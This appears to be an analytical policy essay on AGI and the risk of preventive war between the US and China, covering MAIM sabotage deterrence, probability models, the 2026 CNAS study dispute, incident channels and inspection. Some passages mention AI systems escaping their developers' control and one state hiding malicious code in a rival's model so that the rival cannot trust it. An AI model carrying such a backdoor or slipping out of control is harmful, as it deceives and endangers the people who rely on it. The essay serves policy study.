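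Stokes says the emergence of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable". His study sets out choices for two periods, one when a state is close to AGI and one when only one state has it, but CNAS warns that these might blur together. He wants Washington to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the main performance thresholds. Governments could also agree to monitor one another. A government that tracked only its rival's inputs might overreact to a large data centre that was serving customers, and miss a better algorithm.

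If the arrival of AGI is hard to pinpoint, a government has no obvious deadline for acting, which makes it easier to put off deciding whether to strike. But it also cannot rule out that the deadline is close, and in the earlier model of the closing window, that kind of doubt favoured striking now. Kreps and colleagues ask whether this ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous.

Patell and Guest identify three doubts that might keep a frightened government from attacking. It may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. It may also doubt that the United States is on the way to one, or that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose a government puts the chances of these three things at 40%, 25% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it.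 The chance of all three is then 5%. If it rates the harm of losing its sovereignty at 100 and the harm of a war that prevented this at 10, it should fight only when that chance is above 10%, so it waits.

If a startling test result then leads the government to raise the second chance from 25% to 60%, the danger rises to 12% and the same calculation favours war. Yet the government has learned nothing new about whether such an advantage is possible or what Washington would do with it. If the result was startling only because the company used a better harness than in earlier tests, the government would be going to war because of a change in test software.

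## Proposals to stop a rival's AI project by sabotage or force

In March 2025 the Americans Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace between AI powers. They predicted that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

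### The threat behind MAIM

If one country developed superintelligence, its developers might lose control of it, which would put everyone at risk. If they kept control, their government might be able to impose its will on every other state. A rival therefore has a motive to stop the project even if it doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a series of possible escalating responses. A worried state would start by spying on a rival's project to learn its progress. It could then secretly degrade a training run, launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally destroy the buildings. If the leading state expects this, it has little reason to rush for sole control, because the rush would probably fail.

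The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine the analogy. It is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that has already happened, and everyone can see a nuclear explosion. MAIM is deterrence by denial, in which a state strikes first, before it has suffered any harm, because of what it thinks a rival's project will become. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in which MAIM's proposers made their case to general readers, uses the phrase "preemptive sabotage", but this kind of sabotage is preventive rather than preemptive.

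The three authors do not expect the threat to stay stable on its own. They want governments to make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that a victim can tell limited sabotage from the start of a war. They would put data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and give rivals enough access to tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial work. They also want Washington to state its own threat against destabilising projects explicitly.

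Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from similar assumptions but draw a darker conclusion. They argue that racing to superintelligence makes sense for a state only if the first to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and if governments are rational and understand this. But a rational rival that understands this also has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. A government that thinks superintelligence is worth racing for should therefore expect its rival to be willing to fight over it. Katzke and Futerman use this as an argument against racing at all, whereas "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes MAIM in the hope that the threat of sabotage can keep a dangerous competition slow.

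### Delaney's three claims

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In this version, the United States leads and China is the saboteur, though Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason to attack because it has little hope of competing in AI.

The first claim is that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, with the Communist Party overthrown or the country no longer a great power. Delaney thinks this about 70% likely. A small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most of the research on better AI, and an American system that escaped control would threaten China too. China also has capable spies, and American companies probably cannot keep them out. But the claim depends on the speed of progress. Months to years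 would give China time to notice and become frightened. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead.

Even then, China's government may not be frightened, because some people in China doubt language models and the country's nuclear weapons might still protect it. A spy who copies an American company's plans learns what the company is building, but it is much harder to predict how the finished system would affect the balance of power.

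The second claim, which Delaney considers about 60% likely, is that China would then act and that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. China could begin with cyberattacks or pay American criminals to cut cables and damage grid connections. More extreme measures include assassinating leading researchers, firing conventional missiles, using nuclear weapons against AI sites, and exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the country. Delaney expects the likelihood to fall steeply as the measures become more extreme.

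China's main reason to act is a commitment problem. The United States could promise to respect China's independence, but nobody could enforce that promise once the United States had a decisive advantage. Delaney considers an unusual remedy: American developers would write into their models' rules that the models must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor without the same rule. The United States might not want to bind itself so tightly. China might be safe even without a promise, because the United States could be strong enough to defeat it and still be harmed by doing so. A confrontation could reduce American trade and growth, and some Chinese nuclear weapons might survive.

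China also has good reasons not to attack. A strike on American soil could bring severe retaliation, particularly if Washington had publicly committed to retaliating. China might prefer to stay close behind by stealing or copying American models, though with fewer chips it might struggle to compete even with the same software. Great powers also do not currently fire missiles at the civilian companies of nuclear-armed rivals. Delaney replies that such norms can change quickly, and that attacks on data centres would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun.

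The third claim, also rated at about 60%, is that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. American voters probably care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China might also offer to slow its own projects, which would make a deal easier to accept. But hawks could present any concession as weakness, and American officials might think China was bluffing, since Chinese governments have issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

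Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that these pressures will slow AI development by at least six months, which is the outcome MAIM's supporters hope for. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China seriously delays the American programme and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war.

These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and their product is sensitive to small changes. It rises to 39% if every estimate is raised by ten percentage points and falls to 15% if every one is lowered by ten. The claims also affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate, and American leaders may not race, or may try to race in secret, if they expect an attack that would force them to give way.

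### No agreed line

A government that wants to deter a bid for dominance has to decide what counts as one. The most discussed threshold is the point at which AI systems improve AI without much human help. But companies are handing over this work gradually, so there is no single day when the change happens. The leader could also add chips and lengthen training runs in steps that each seem too small to justify a war.

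Delaney collects answers to this objection, drawing on a reply to MAIM's critics by Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja. One answer is that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has not said exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before an allied country shot it down, but Russia would probably send more drones if it knew that no ally would ever shoot one down. Another answer is that the saboteur can start with small attacks to show what it will not tolerate, which leaves time to negotiate before anyone uses missiles.

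Both answers have some force, but the NATO example makes MAIM look better than it is. Radar can track a drone across a border, and both governments know roughly where the border is. An AI company might cross China's line without anyone in Washington knowing that the line existed or that the company had reached it. Beijing would then launch the small attack meant as a warning when it already thought it was running out of time.

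### Seeing too little or too much

Even with an agreed line, a government would have to detect when its rival crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that China or the United States might miss the signs of an advance that could let the other dominate it, or might mistake its rival's normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly.

Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. If its rival's analysts recognise a real bid 80% of the time and mistake 10% of ordinary projects for one, about seven in ten alarms will be false. If they demanded stronger evidence, they might mistake only 2% of ordinary projects for a bid, and most alarms would be correct, but they might then recognise a real bid only half the time.

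Better access would reduce both errors. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work might oppose giving AI companies the strongest possible security, because weaker security lets rivals see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But weaker security might also let spies or criminal gangs steal the model. People who would rather see the United States win the race have reason to want hardened data centres and training spread over many sites.

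### Sabotage whose result nobody can see

A saboteur may not know whether its attack worked. Robert Johnson worried about this with raids on Chinese reactors, and the damage to a corrupted training run would be even harder to judge from outside.

Suppose China secretly damages an American project and thinks there is a 60% chance it has stopped the work. The company then stops announcing results. A ruined project would go quiet 90% of the time, but a surviving one might also go quiet 60% of the time, because its managers had discovered the intrusion and tightened secrecy. The silence should therefore raise China's estimate that the project has stopped from 60% to only 69%. A government frightened enough to attack once may not accept a 31% chance of having failed. It could attack again with something more destructive, even if the first attack had succeeded.

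Covert sabotage can also damage a project without deterring the rival. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, including faulty chips and software errors. If engineers blame one of these for damage that China caused, they will repair the system and carry on, and Washington will receive no warning. An accident could also convince American officials that China had attacked them. Open sabotage would avoid this confusion, but it would make retaliation more likely.

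A state could also weaken a rival by making it doubt its own AI. Delaney points out that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. If the United States could not disprove the claim, its generals might be unwilling to rely on the model for anything important. China would then have reduced the military advantage it feared without destroying anything. But this would work only while the Americans could not inspect their models well enough to find the code or rule it out.

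### How much time an attack would buy

Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find, and a few of them hold much of the computing power behind the most capable models. This helps an attacker. But chips can be replaced, and a government whose AI industry has been attacked may organise what is left of it more efficiently.

If an attack destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips and the country could double its stock every year, it would need a little over three years to rebuild it. But if its leading project had used a fifth of all the chips before the attack, and the government then gave that project every surviving chip, the project would have half as many as before and would recover in about a year. The delay would be longer if the attacker also destroyed power stations or chip factories.

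As with the strikes once considered on China's bomb programme, the value of a delay depends largely on what happens during it. A delay is worth more if the two governments use the time to negotiate or to make the technology safer, and less if the victim uses it to move its computers underground.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War and proposes making the AI industry more resilient, based on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. If an attack would achieve little, a rival has less reason to launch one. But MAIM deters a bid for dominance only while AI projects are easy to disrupt, so a government cannot fully pursue both strategies. Although resilience reassures a country that fears sabotage, it may alarm a rival that was relying on the ability to sabotage that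 country's projects for its own safety.

Whether a threat of sabotage is desirable is a separate question from whether states will make one. Delaney compares three futures: the threats lead to nuclear war, they lead to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States wins the race. To illustrate the comparison with invented values, a safe future led by the United States might be worth 100, a safe future shared with China 90, and either a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI zero.

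If developers have a 50% chance of making superintelligence safe in a race and an 80% chance after a slowdown, the race is worth 50 and the slowdown 72. Threats are then better than a race if their chance of causing a war is below about 31%. If the chances of safety are instead 80% and 90%, the race is worth 80 and the slowdown 81, and even a 2% risk of war is too high. People who agree about how China would behave can therefore still disagree about MAIM because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe.

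### Who would be more likely to attack

MAIM concerns an attack by a state that is behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that a state may be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. They developed a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

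A state without AGI may hold back even though it has more to lose, because it has to guess how likely the feared loss is, whether a strike would work and how much harm a war would do. Suppose it puts the harm from a rival's monopoly at 100 but thinks there is only a 30% chance that AGI would give anyone such power. It gives a strike a 50% chance of working and puts the harm from the war at 20. Striking would prevent 15 units of harm on average, less than the war would cause, so the state waits.

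A state with a monopoly on AGI has seen what the technology can do, and may be able to use it to plan an attack that is more reliable and does the state itself less harm. Losing the monopoly might do it only 40 units of harm, because a second AGI power would be its equal rather than its master. But if the state is 90% sure it will otherwise lose the monopoly, and thinks a strike has an 80% chance of preventing that, it expects the strike to prevent almost 29 units of harm. This is more than the 15 units it expects to suffer from striking, so it attacks.

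These numbers are invented, and the outcome was different in the closest historical case, when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly. AGI might make an attack much easier than atomic bombs did, but it might also give the monopolist ways to stay ahead without a war.

Uncertainty can make the weaker state more or less likely to attack. Even a small chance of losing its independence may be enough to make it attack, but doubt about AGI's power or about the strike itself gives it reason to wait. In the example, the state would attack if it raised its estimate of the danger from 30% to more than 40%, or if it thought a strike had more than a two-in-three chance of working.

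In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark infers from the study that if leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in powerful AI, people who explain the technology to them may be making war more likely. Clark thinks most people would find it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he does not consider that a complete answer. One policy that Delaney lists for supporters of MAIM, increasing China's concern about a race to superintelligence, has the same problem. It would make the threat of sabotage more believable, but it would also make sabotage more likely.

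### Root's games

In the simplest game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which Root (2026) wrote for RAND, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each state does better by sabotaging, whether the other cooperates or not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sabotage even without doubt about the other's technology or intentions. The following payoffs have the same structure but are illustrative and not Root's own. The American payoff comes first.

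| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. Sabotage is better for the United States in both cases, so perfect information about China's plans would not change the American choice.

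Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which often makes cooperation easier because states can punish cheating later. In the table, a state that sabotages a cooperative rival gains 1 immediately, but it loses 2 in every later round if the rival responds by sabotaging from then on. The state does better to keep cooperating if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before.

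A wonder weapon can undo this cooperation. If it raises the payoff for one-sided sabotage from 4 to 10, a state will cooperate only if it values each round at least 78% as much as the one before. If the weapon would also let its owner win outright, the victim may have no later round in which to punish the sabotage.

In the last version of the model, Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, and AI systems whose goals conflict with those of their makers. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation. If any sabotage by either side increases them enough to lower each country's payoff in the table by 2, sabotaging a cooperative rival pays only 2, which is less than cooperating pays. But if the rival is going to sabotage, the best reply is still to do the same, which gives −1 where cooperation would give −2. Each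 country now does better to cooperate if it thinks the chance of sabotage by the other is below 50%.

Doubt about the rival's intentions now decides the outcome, though it did not matter in the first game. Reassurance could be enough between two governments that saw a shared danger, but it would be useless if they saw none. RAND has also modelled a different choice, whether to speed up AGI development. In that model, governments weigh the advantage of being first against dangers such as losing control of AI or starting a war. Researchers can use such models to work out how a government's beliefs lead to its choices, but not to determine which beliefs are right.

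### The dispute over Stokes's study

The argument moved from journals and newsletters into newspapers in August 2026 because of *Superpowers and AGI*, a study by Jacob Stokes that CNAS published on 27 August. Stokes recommended that the United States run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China developed it first. The recommendations in the study's summary do not include bombing.

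Stokes considers sabotaging the leading state's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack in a passage of the full study quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He thought cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He called missiles and bombs "the final option" and said they would be the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to escalation. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir, he distinguished between the two because states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal behaviour short of war, whereas bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

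Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September, saying that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks the next day and said the study covered preventive strikes before China had developed AGI. According to the newspaper, Stokes wrote that officials would have to choose targets and weapons and consider whether a strike would lead to a general war.

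The newspaper's headline, that the United States was "urged to consider" military strikes, was a fair if dramatic summary. TechRadar's headline presented an option that Stokes had called the most dangerous as an instruction to bomb. The article also claimed that the study presented AGI as inevitable, although Stokes had only assumed its arrival for the sake of argument. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, described the strikes first as a proposal and then as a recommendation. A Chinese official who read only the headlines would have thought that a former White House aide wanted the United States to start a war.

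Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that such ideas could reach official policy when analysts moved into government, and that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. It also wrote that the study raised the idea of a "preemptive strike", though nobody had suggested that a Chinese attack was imminent.

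Stokes had spoken of working "backwards from the science to the policy implications". Global Times took this as an admission that influencing policy had been the aim from the start, though that is what think tanks exist to do. In the longer quotation in the South China Morning Post, he was comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which earlier policymakers had to understand before they could decide what to do about them.

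Some Americans objected too. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes's call to decide in advance what evidence would be needed partly answers this objection about doubtful intent, because officials who set a standard before a crisis may find it harder to lower during one.

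A study of this kind can also make an attack less likely, as Robert Johnson's may have in 1964. The method Stokes recommends is already in use. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND "Day After AGI" exercise run much like Robot Insurgency. Such an exercise could reveal that officials do not know which buildings to attack or how to tell whether an attack had worked.

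Beijing cannot easily tell whether a government is studying a strike to understand the risks or preparing to carry it out. There is also a precedent for attacking data centres. Iran hit Amazon facilities with missiles during its 2026 war with the United States, as TechRadar noted, though the war was already under way and the facilities were in the Gulf.

### Proposals and policy

Neither the United States nor China is known to have adopted MAIM, or to have announced a level of AI capability at which it would attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote as private citizens, and Stokes had left government. The Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang attacked Stokes's study but acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, but its editorials are not formal statements of policy.

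In public, the US and Chinese governments have moved towards talks. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion, and in September they agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

None of this rules out secret plans. The Joint Chiefs' 1963 plan to bomb China's nuclear sites stayed secret for decades. If either government now has a similar plan for data centres, it probably would not disclose it, so its rival has to consider that one may exist.

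## Ways to reduce the doubt between the United States and China

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Washington the same month, agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help each government work out who was behind a hostile act. It would help them much less in judging each other's intentions and AI capabilities, and researchers have proposed other measures to reduce those doubts.

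### The incident channel

The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text used the ordinary term, "AI".

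Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Most researchers use the term more narrowly, so a Chinese officer could think the American text covered only future systems. Officials could easily clear up the misunderstanding in advance, but doing so in a crisis might take hours.

Other gaps are more serious. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would staff each end of the channel and whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche thought a hotline could be a step in the right direction. But he wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

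Denying that an intrusion was deliberate would not help much. A warning sent before the victim notices the intrusion is better evidence that it was an accident, because an attacker would seldom give itself away. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion by an American AI agent is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. If Washington would send an early warning in 60% of accidents but only 2% of deliberate intrusions, a warning lowers the chance that this one was deliberate from 50% to about 3%.

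Once the channel exists, however, the lack of a warning becomes more alarming. With the same figures, an intrusion that Chinese investigators discovered without a warning would be 71% likely to be deliberate. A delay like OpenAI's 83 days in the Medicare case could make an accident look like an attack. The channel will therefore work only as well as AI companies can detect and report what their agents have done.

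US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither man commands soldiers or spies, so they would have to pass any message about an intrusion into a military network to other officials quickly. If the channel remains tied to the trade talks, a trade dispute could also interrupt it. Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips days before the two presidents met again in November, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

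### The November meetings

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could help each government interpret the other's published results, though it would reveal little about models a company had not announced.

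Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. In Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". By contrast, when Xi met President Biden in November 2024, both governments put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

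Neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would have to define what counts as a major military action and decide how much human involvement is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A foreign government could hardly tell whether an officer was weighing those recommendations or approving them all.

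United Daily News reported that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next AI dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the dialogue was still due that month and proposed that it turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

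### Promises about future power

Even with a perfect incident channel, China would still not know what the United States would do with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. They call this policy restraint and consider four kinds of costly signal.

A government ties its hands by making a promise that it would suffer for breaking. For example, the United States could vow publicly to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and breaking the vow would damage its reputation. A sunk cost is money the government pays immediately and cannot recover, such as funding for research on making AI models obey a rule about sovereignty. If it must keep paying for that research every year, the later payments are installment costs. A government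 pays a reducible cost at the start and recovers it by keeping its word. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

Patell and Guest think sunk and installment costs would not work here. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20. An aggressive American government would gain 50 by dominating its rivals, while a restrained one would gain nothing. To avoid the war, the restrained government would pay up to 20 for a convincing signal. The aggressive one would pay up to 70, because the signal would also give it time to gain the power to dominate. China would therefore learn nothing about which kind of government it faced from seeing the United States pay.

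Tying hands and reducible costs can change what an aggressive government does later. If it would lose more than 50 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive government is better off keeping it. China still can't tell which kind of government it faces, but it doesn't need to, because either kind would keep the promise.

Finding a penalty that stays large enough is difficult. If AI made the American economy ten times bigger, a deposit worth 5% of a year's output today would then be worth only 0.5%. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They speculatively suggest depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A very powerful America might also take its deposit back by force, though it would have to overcome both the holder and China at once.

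A government's aims may also change, which is called the type shift problem. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has only about two years left in office. Even the same leader might become more aggressive once domination looked easy. Regular diplomacy can provide some evidence that a government's aims have not changed, but private assurances are easy to give.

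A foreclosure guarantee would avoid these problems by making an attack impossible. One version is an AI system that cannot help dominate another country or always refuses to. Another is a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. Developers cannot yet make AI models refuse such requests reliably, and a model that did refuse might still help build a successor that did not. A model that seemed harmless could still contribute to research that led to new weapons. The United States would also have to prove that it was not hiding another system.

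Patell and Guest also propose measures that need no new technology, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes. Such a law would need careful wording. One bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could be over sooner and involve no soldiers. Some of these measures could also alarm China. If the Pentagon announced new rules for secret weapons made with AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

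### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

None of these measures would fully reassure a government that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. Patell and Guest think real governments will be less certain, so a modest signal may be enough.

The frightened government in the earlier example would fight if it thought the chance of American domination was above 10%. A startling test result had raised that chance to 12%, because the government saw a 24% chance that Washington would gain a decisive advantage and a 50% chance that Washington would then misuse it. With the chance of an advantage still at 24%, the government would wait if it put the chance of misuse below about 42%. A signal that lowered the chance of misuse to 40% would therefore be enough, bringing the overall danger down to 9.6%. If the government were certain that Washington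 would gain the advantage, Washington would have to convince it that the chance of misuse was below 10%. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, Washington's promise not to misuse its advantage has to hold only until then.

The promise of restraint is the strongest part of Patell and Guest's case, but it covers only threats to a country's survival. The United States could keep that promise and still use its advantage to make China give way over Taiwan. In Powell's model, a declining state may fight to avoid a smaller loss than that, so the United States could show restraint as Patell and Guest define it and still not prevent a war.

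### Making an attack pointless

Mazarr agrees that promises would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He still proposes that both formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and that Washington show restraint in using new AI capabilities. He also wants better intelligence about China's progress and enough American investment to keep pace with it. But he mainly proposes resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure and preparing society to recover from AI-enabled attacks. Resilience would make the United States safer even if China broke its promise.

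Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to confirm its discoveries, and factories would have to make the products, so he doubts that any single advance would let one country dominate the other. He reports that Chinese experts also mostly see the competition as gradual. He thinks a series of smaller harms is more likely, such as a terrorist making a lethal pathogen with AI's help, and both governments have reason to prevent these. He accepts that a single clear threshold could frighten leaders into acting.

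Frelinger and Mueller depend less on a forecast, because they want measures that would help to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. Their Rideout strategy would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. China would not have to trust an American promise for this to work, but it might fear the new defences. If the United States could counter China's most advanced weapons, it could attack China at less risk to itself, and Beijing could not rule out such an attack.

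Resilience can also make a country harder to assess. Mazarr suggests hiding parts of the American AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If both governments followed this advice, each would be harder to attack but would know less about the other.

### Inspecting chips and data centres

The American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examine this conflict between openness and safety in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). To enforce an arms agreement, each side must see enough of the other's weapons to know that it is complying, but what inspectors see may also make a country easier to attack. An agreement is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing too much. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is often impossible, citing evidence from Iraq after the Gulf War, the Cold War and the arms competition between the world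 wars. Iran has given a similar reason for keeping inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think inspection is an especially hard problem for AI. Nuclear programmes use distinctive facilities, but a bank and an army may use the same AI. Inspectors looking for a military project would therefore have to examine many commercial and military secrets.

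Inspectors would also have to rule out undeclared projects. Suppose the United States has five million AI chips and a dangerous secret project would need 100,000 of them. Chinese inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the chips. But Chinese military planners could use a list of the chips' locations to find nearly all of America's computing power.

The harm from such a list depends on the site. Satellites can already photograph the largest data centres, so admitting inspectors to them would reveal few new targets. The greater danger there is theft, because an inspector who saw enough of a training run to judge its purpose might also learn how to build a better model. At small or hidden sites, an inspection would also reveal the location. The United States might let inspectors count chips at the large sites but not at others, where a secret project is more likely to be.

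Engineers might build controls into AI chips that limit what the chips can do, and a government might then need to reveal less about its models to reassure its rival. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one such design could take several years to develop. Chips made before then would probably lack the controls, so inspectors would still have to find those chips.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower arrangement in which leading states and companies agree to make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI. The agreement might require watermarks or separate hardware, and companies might cooperate to win government contracts. This would help with the problem Jervis described, that offensive and defensive postures can look alike. But a government planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to leave off the watermark, so the arrangement would be most useful between governments that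 were already fairly cautious.

### Whether faster development would bring clarity

In the same volume, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot judge one another's progress. She estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and argues that reaching it sooner, with enough openness for rivals to follow one another's progress, could make war less likely.

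She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She wants companies and governments to publish test results and let others track how much computing power they use. She suggests that AGI, once it existed, could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If both sides' systems made similar forecasts, the two countries' leaders might misread each other less often.

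Part of her case is arithmetic. A 1% annual chance of war adds up to about 18% over twenty years. If the ambiguous period lasted only five years, the total risk would be lower as long as the annual chance stayed below about 4%. But a race might raise the annual chance above that, and the danger might not end when AGI arrived. Burdette and Demelash warned that its first owner might attack to keep its monopoly.

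Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, argues that competition is already making developers careless. He observed in 2025 that AI companies were giving outside testers days or weeks with new models, while two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. He expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If that forecast is right, the ambiguous period will be short even if no one tries to shorten it.

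Kreps admits that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive could lose its advantage, which gives both a reason to hide their work. She also accepts that governments relying on the same AI systems might share the same mistakes. Openness can also make a close race more dangerous, as in the race models described earlier. Faster progress has not brought much clarity so far, since by 2026 the strongest models had become too capable for some of the tests outsiders used to measure them.

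The Cold War offers limited support for her argument. The Cuban missile crisis came a year after satellite photographs had dispelled fears of a missile gap. Washington knew more about Soviet missiles by then, but it did not know from this that Khrushchev would send some to Cuba. The United States also gained this knowledge through better observation, not a faster arms race. Governments could likewise publish test results and track computing power, as Kreps recommends, without speeding up AI development.
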